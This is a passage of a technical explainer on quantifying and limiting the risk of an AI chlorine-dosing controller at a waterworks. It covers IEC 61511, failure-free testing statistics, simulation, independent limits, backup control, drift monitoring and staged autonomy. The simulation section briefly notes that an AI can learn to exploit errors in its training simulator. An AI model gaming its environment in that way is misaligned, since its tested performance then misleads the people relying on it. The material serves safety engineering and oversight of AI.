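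Chambers and colleagues also found teams that split the starting event into several small errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were independent. A team assessing an AI could make the same mistake by multiplying the chance of a bad dose by the chance that the AI's confidence score fails to flag it, even though one gap in the training data could cause both.

The owner needs a separate calculation for the hazard of too little chlorine, because the 4 mg/L limit does not prevent it and could cause it if a severe storm required 5 mg/L.

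### Checking the credits against IEC 61511

IEC 61511 limits how reliable a team may assume the ordinary control system is, which the standard calls the basic process control system. Under the first edition, IEC (2003), the team must not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than one per 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. Assuming one wrong setpoint in ten years is therefore just within the limit.

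One failure per loop in ten years may not be a good estimate for an AI. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a member of the American committee that works on the standard, considers the figure pessimistic for ordinary control loops. At that rate, a small plant with 100 loops would have about ten loop failures a year. But an AI that sets a dose every five minutes makes more than a million decisions in ten years. To use the same figure for the AI, the owner needs evidence that no more than one in a million of those decisions is seriously wrong.

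The standard also limits the credit for any protection layer in the ordinary control system. In another episode of the podcast, Kenexis explains that the current edition credits such a layer with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The dose limit and the alarm are each credited with that full factor. AIChE's table of typical values gives the same one-in-ten figure, but only if the control system is not associated with the event that starts the accident.

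IEC 61511 is slightly less strict on this last point. The team may count one sufficiently independent protection layer in the ordinary control system if that system starts the event, or two if something else does. At the waterworks, the AI's setpoint, the dose limit and the alarm all pass through the ordinary control system. Marszal considers three too many in a similar example.

The team must therefore drop either the limit or the alarm from the original calculation:

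0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

The result is one accident in 10,000 years, which only just meets the target. The pessimistic estimate stays at one in 1,000 years because the alarm was already excluded from it.

It is safer to treat the AI as part of the control system until the owner can show that it shares nothing important with the limit and the alarm. The owner could reasonably argue that both layers count under the rule because the AI runs on its own server, so the ordinary control system does not start the event. But each layer must also be independent of whatever does start the event, and an alarm that uses the AI's analyser is not.

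The trip has to meet stricter requirements. The standard's lowest safety integrity level covers failure rates no better than one in 100. IEC (2003) also says that a safety device should not double as an ordinary control device if its failure would both cause the problem and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable.

The 2003 edition lets owners use some general-purpose controllers in safety systems because of their good record elsewhere. But at the second safety integrity level, an assessment must show that such a controller "does not use artificial intelligence".

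### What failure-free hours can show

The least certain number in the calculation is how often the AI makes a serious error. The owner might hope to measure this by running the AI and counting its serious errors.

If errors occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / T

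To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours, the works would need 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that if the true rate were above this bound, a run this long without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

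A single failure makes the task much longer:

| Serious errors during the test | Hours needed | Years at one works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 54 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 72 |

By the same rule, four years without a failure rule out only rates above about three failures in four years. The same limit applies when a supplier cites a long successful run, such as the one at Yokkaichi. If the owner retrains the model every month and treats each version as new, no version runs long enough to rule out a rate of three failures a month.

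Thirty waterworks with the same AI could collect 300,000 hours in just over a year. But if they all draw from the same river, they will experience the same mild winter, and their hours will provide less information than 300,000 independent hours would. Salako and Zhao (2022) studied this problem in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* and found that an assessor who starts testing without enough confidence in the software will eventually become less confident, even if the results are favourable. A likely reason is that a long run of successes may mean the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions.

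Some industries need far lower failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that rate through failure-free operation alone.

Testing alone can't establish that the works meets its accident target either, since showing a rate of one accident in 10,000 years would take 30,000 failure-free years. The owner has to rely on independent safeguards, which are easier to test separately. For example, 300 consecutive successful tests of the trip would support a failure rate of one in 100.

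### What simulation can add

A hundred copies of a simulator running at 100 times normal speed would complete 300,000 simulated hours in 30 hours. But most of those hours would cover ordinary days with clear water, which reveal little about how the controller would act in a storm.

It is more useful to simulate the difficult events directly. Suppose the works has 20 a year, such as storms, dirty analysers and sudden stops in the flow, and the AI makes serious errors only during these. To keep such errors to one in ten years, it must fail in no more than one event in 200. The rule of three also works for separate trials, so the owner needs

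3 / n = 1 / 200, so n = 600

simulated events without a failure. The STPA and HAZOP worksheets supply the list. The simulator should vary how severe each event is, when it begins and what else is happening. It must also keep the true chlorine level separate from the analyser's reading, or it can't represent a dirty analyser.

These 600 successes are useful evidence only if the simulated events resemble real ones. Engineers can check this by simulating past storms and comparing the results with the works' records. If developers also train the AI in a simulator, the test should use a different one, because an AI can learn to exploit errors in its training simulator. Even with a good simulator, the test covers only the dangers that someone thought to list.

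*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that realistic simulation or automated testing may make sufficient testing feasible for some systems. It also describes a Bayesian method in which good evidence from before the test reduces the hours of testing needed. This method could help an owner with a simple, well-understood controller, but an owner with a new learned model may have little basis for strong confidence before testing.

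### New methods for scoring the risk of AI agents

Researchers have proposed other ways to put numbers on AI risk, especially for agents that plan several steps and call tools. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, trace a failure through seven parts of a system, including sensors, data, computing, actuators and timing. They then calculate a score:

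R = (F × Rᵢ × E × S × A) / K

F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ how easily it can reach the system, E how easily it can succeed, S how severe the result is, and A how much the damage spreads. K is the chance of catastrophe without the safeguards divided by the chance with them.

K is the most useful part because it measures what a safeguard achieves. For a simulated warehouse robot, K was 1.527, and safeguards reduced the chance of catastrophe within the 0.75 seconds simulated from about 77% to 50.6%.

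The robot's overall score was 2,563,283, with no unit. Karim and colleagues say that such scores are suitable for comparisons but do not estimate actual loss. A waterworks owner could use them to compare two designs but not to check a target of one accident in 10,000 years. The method also assumes an attacker, so F would have to be redefined before the method could cover decision integrity risk in the narrow sense.

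*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks for language model agents. The first compares the plan with the user's instructions and rules. The second determines whether the agent has approval to act under current conditions. The third monitors the action while it happens. Each check has a stated probability of working.

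A single working protection layer can prevent an accident, but Bensalem and colleagues need all three checks to succeed because each covers a different danger. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the guaranteed overall success rate is only 97%. With 288 decisions a day, that guarantee would allow almost nine unsafe ones, so each check would have to be far more reliable.

The proposal does not yet provide those probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues say that estimating them from an agent's connected decisions and keeping them valid as conditions drift are open problems. Both proposals can help a team organise its analysis, but the plant still needs independent safeguards with either one.

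### Fixed limits outside the AI

The owner's first improvements are to move the dose limit to a small separate controller that the AI can't change, and to give the alarm its own analyser. If the AI still makes one serious error a year, the estimate becomes

1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one accident in 10,000 years. The works now meets its target without a better AI. The alarm is the only protection layer left in the ordinary control system, so the calculation also follows IEC 61511's rule. The team still has to check for shared causes such as the power supply, because this result leaves no margin.

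The limit should also cover the pump's speed because, as the stuck flow meter showed, an acceptable dose setpoint can produce an overdose. With a 10% hypochlorite solution, 40 litres an hour gives 4 mg/L at full flow. At night, when the flow is 250 cubic metres an hour, the same pump speed gives 16 mg/L. The separate controller therefore needs its own flow measurement, or a lower speed limit at night.

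During a severe storm, operators may need to raise the dose limit for a few hours. The works can require a second person to approve the change, and can reset the limit automatically afterwards. The AI can request the change but should not be able to make it.

### A simpler backup controller

The works also needs another way to set the dose when the AI is unavailable or can't be trusted. A second copy of the AI would help after a computer crash, but if the first copy chose a wrong dose, the second would probably choose it too. Kenexis explains that IEC 61511 doesn't count even an ordinary standby controller as independent of the main one, because the two share components and the standby takes over only if the system detects a fault.

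A simpler controller could add 2.5 mg/L in proportion to the flow, without using the analyser. It would waste some chemical on clear days and could not adapt to a storm, so it should alert an operator whenever it takes over. However, a dirty analyser or unusual river water can't distort its dose. It still depends on the flow meter, so the separate speed limit matters.

An AI may choose bad doses while its computer runs normally, so the switch to the backup has to depend on plant measurements as well as on crashes. The works could switch when the AI has sent nothing for ten minutes, when two chlorine analysers differ by more than 0.3 mg/L after allowing for the time water takes to travel between them, or when the river water is outside the range in the training data. Running on the backup for one day a month would confirm that the backup works and show how much chemical the AI saves.

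### Monitoring for drift

Suppose the analyser's chlorine reading drifts low by 0.02 mg/L a day. The AI raises the dose to keep the reading constant, so after 30 days the true chlorine level is 0.6 mg/L too high. If staff test a water sample by hand every week and act on a difference of 0.2 mg/L, they will find the problem on day 14, when the error is 0.28 mg/L.

Chemical use provides another check. The works uses 480 litres of solution a day at 2 mg/L and 624 litres, or 30% more, at 2.6 mg/L. Warm weather or dirty river water can also increase use, so a rise should prompt a check of the analyser rather than an automatic shutdown.

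ISACA, an association for IT auditors and risk managers, warns that a drifting model may still give confident recommendations, so model drift needs a different test. The owner can have the AI predict the chlorine level at the trip's analyser, compare each prediction with the later reading, and track the average error each week. If the error grows, something has changed, and a hand test can help show whether it was the instrument or the process.

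*Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (Thermos, 2026) also recommends watching for changes in how much operators rely on the AI. At the waterworks, fewer hand tests would be a warning sign. Drift alerts, like any alerts about rare events, need a low false alarm rate.

### Widening control authority in stages

Thermos describes autonomy as a gradual transfer of authority, with more evidence required at each stage. ISACA likewise advises starting with advice only, and having a tested way back to manual control. At the waterworks the stages could be:

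| Stage | What the AI may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Calculate doses that operators don't see | Engineers can explain where its doses differ from the operators' |
| Advice | Recommend doses for operators to enter | The hidden trial included at least one storm |
| Narrow control | Set any dose from 1.8 to 2.2 mg/L | Staff have reviewed every recommendation that operators refused, and the backup takes over correctly in every test |
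| Wide control | Set any dose from 1 to 4 mg/L | The AI has handled 600 simulated events without a serious error |

The owner should decide in advance what would move the AI back a stage, such as a serious error, a rise in the number of commands the limit blocks, or two failed drift checks in a month. A retrained model should return to the hidden stage, at least long enough to repeat the simulated events and compare its choices with the old version's.

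The AI's authority can also change from hour to hour. Bensalem and colleagues propose that an agent's permitted actions, and how long it may act before a check, should shrink as conditions worsen. The works could let the AI only advise whenever the river becomes unusually muddy, but this would stop it from changing the dose itself during storms, when a fast, well-judged change would help most. An owner who wants the AI to set the dose during storms has to test it on storms first.
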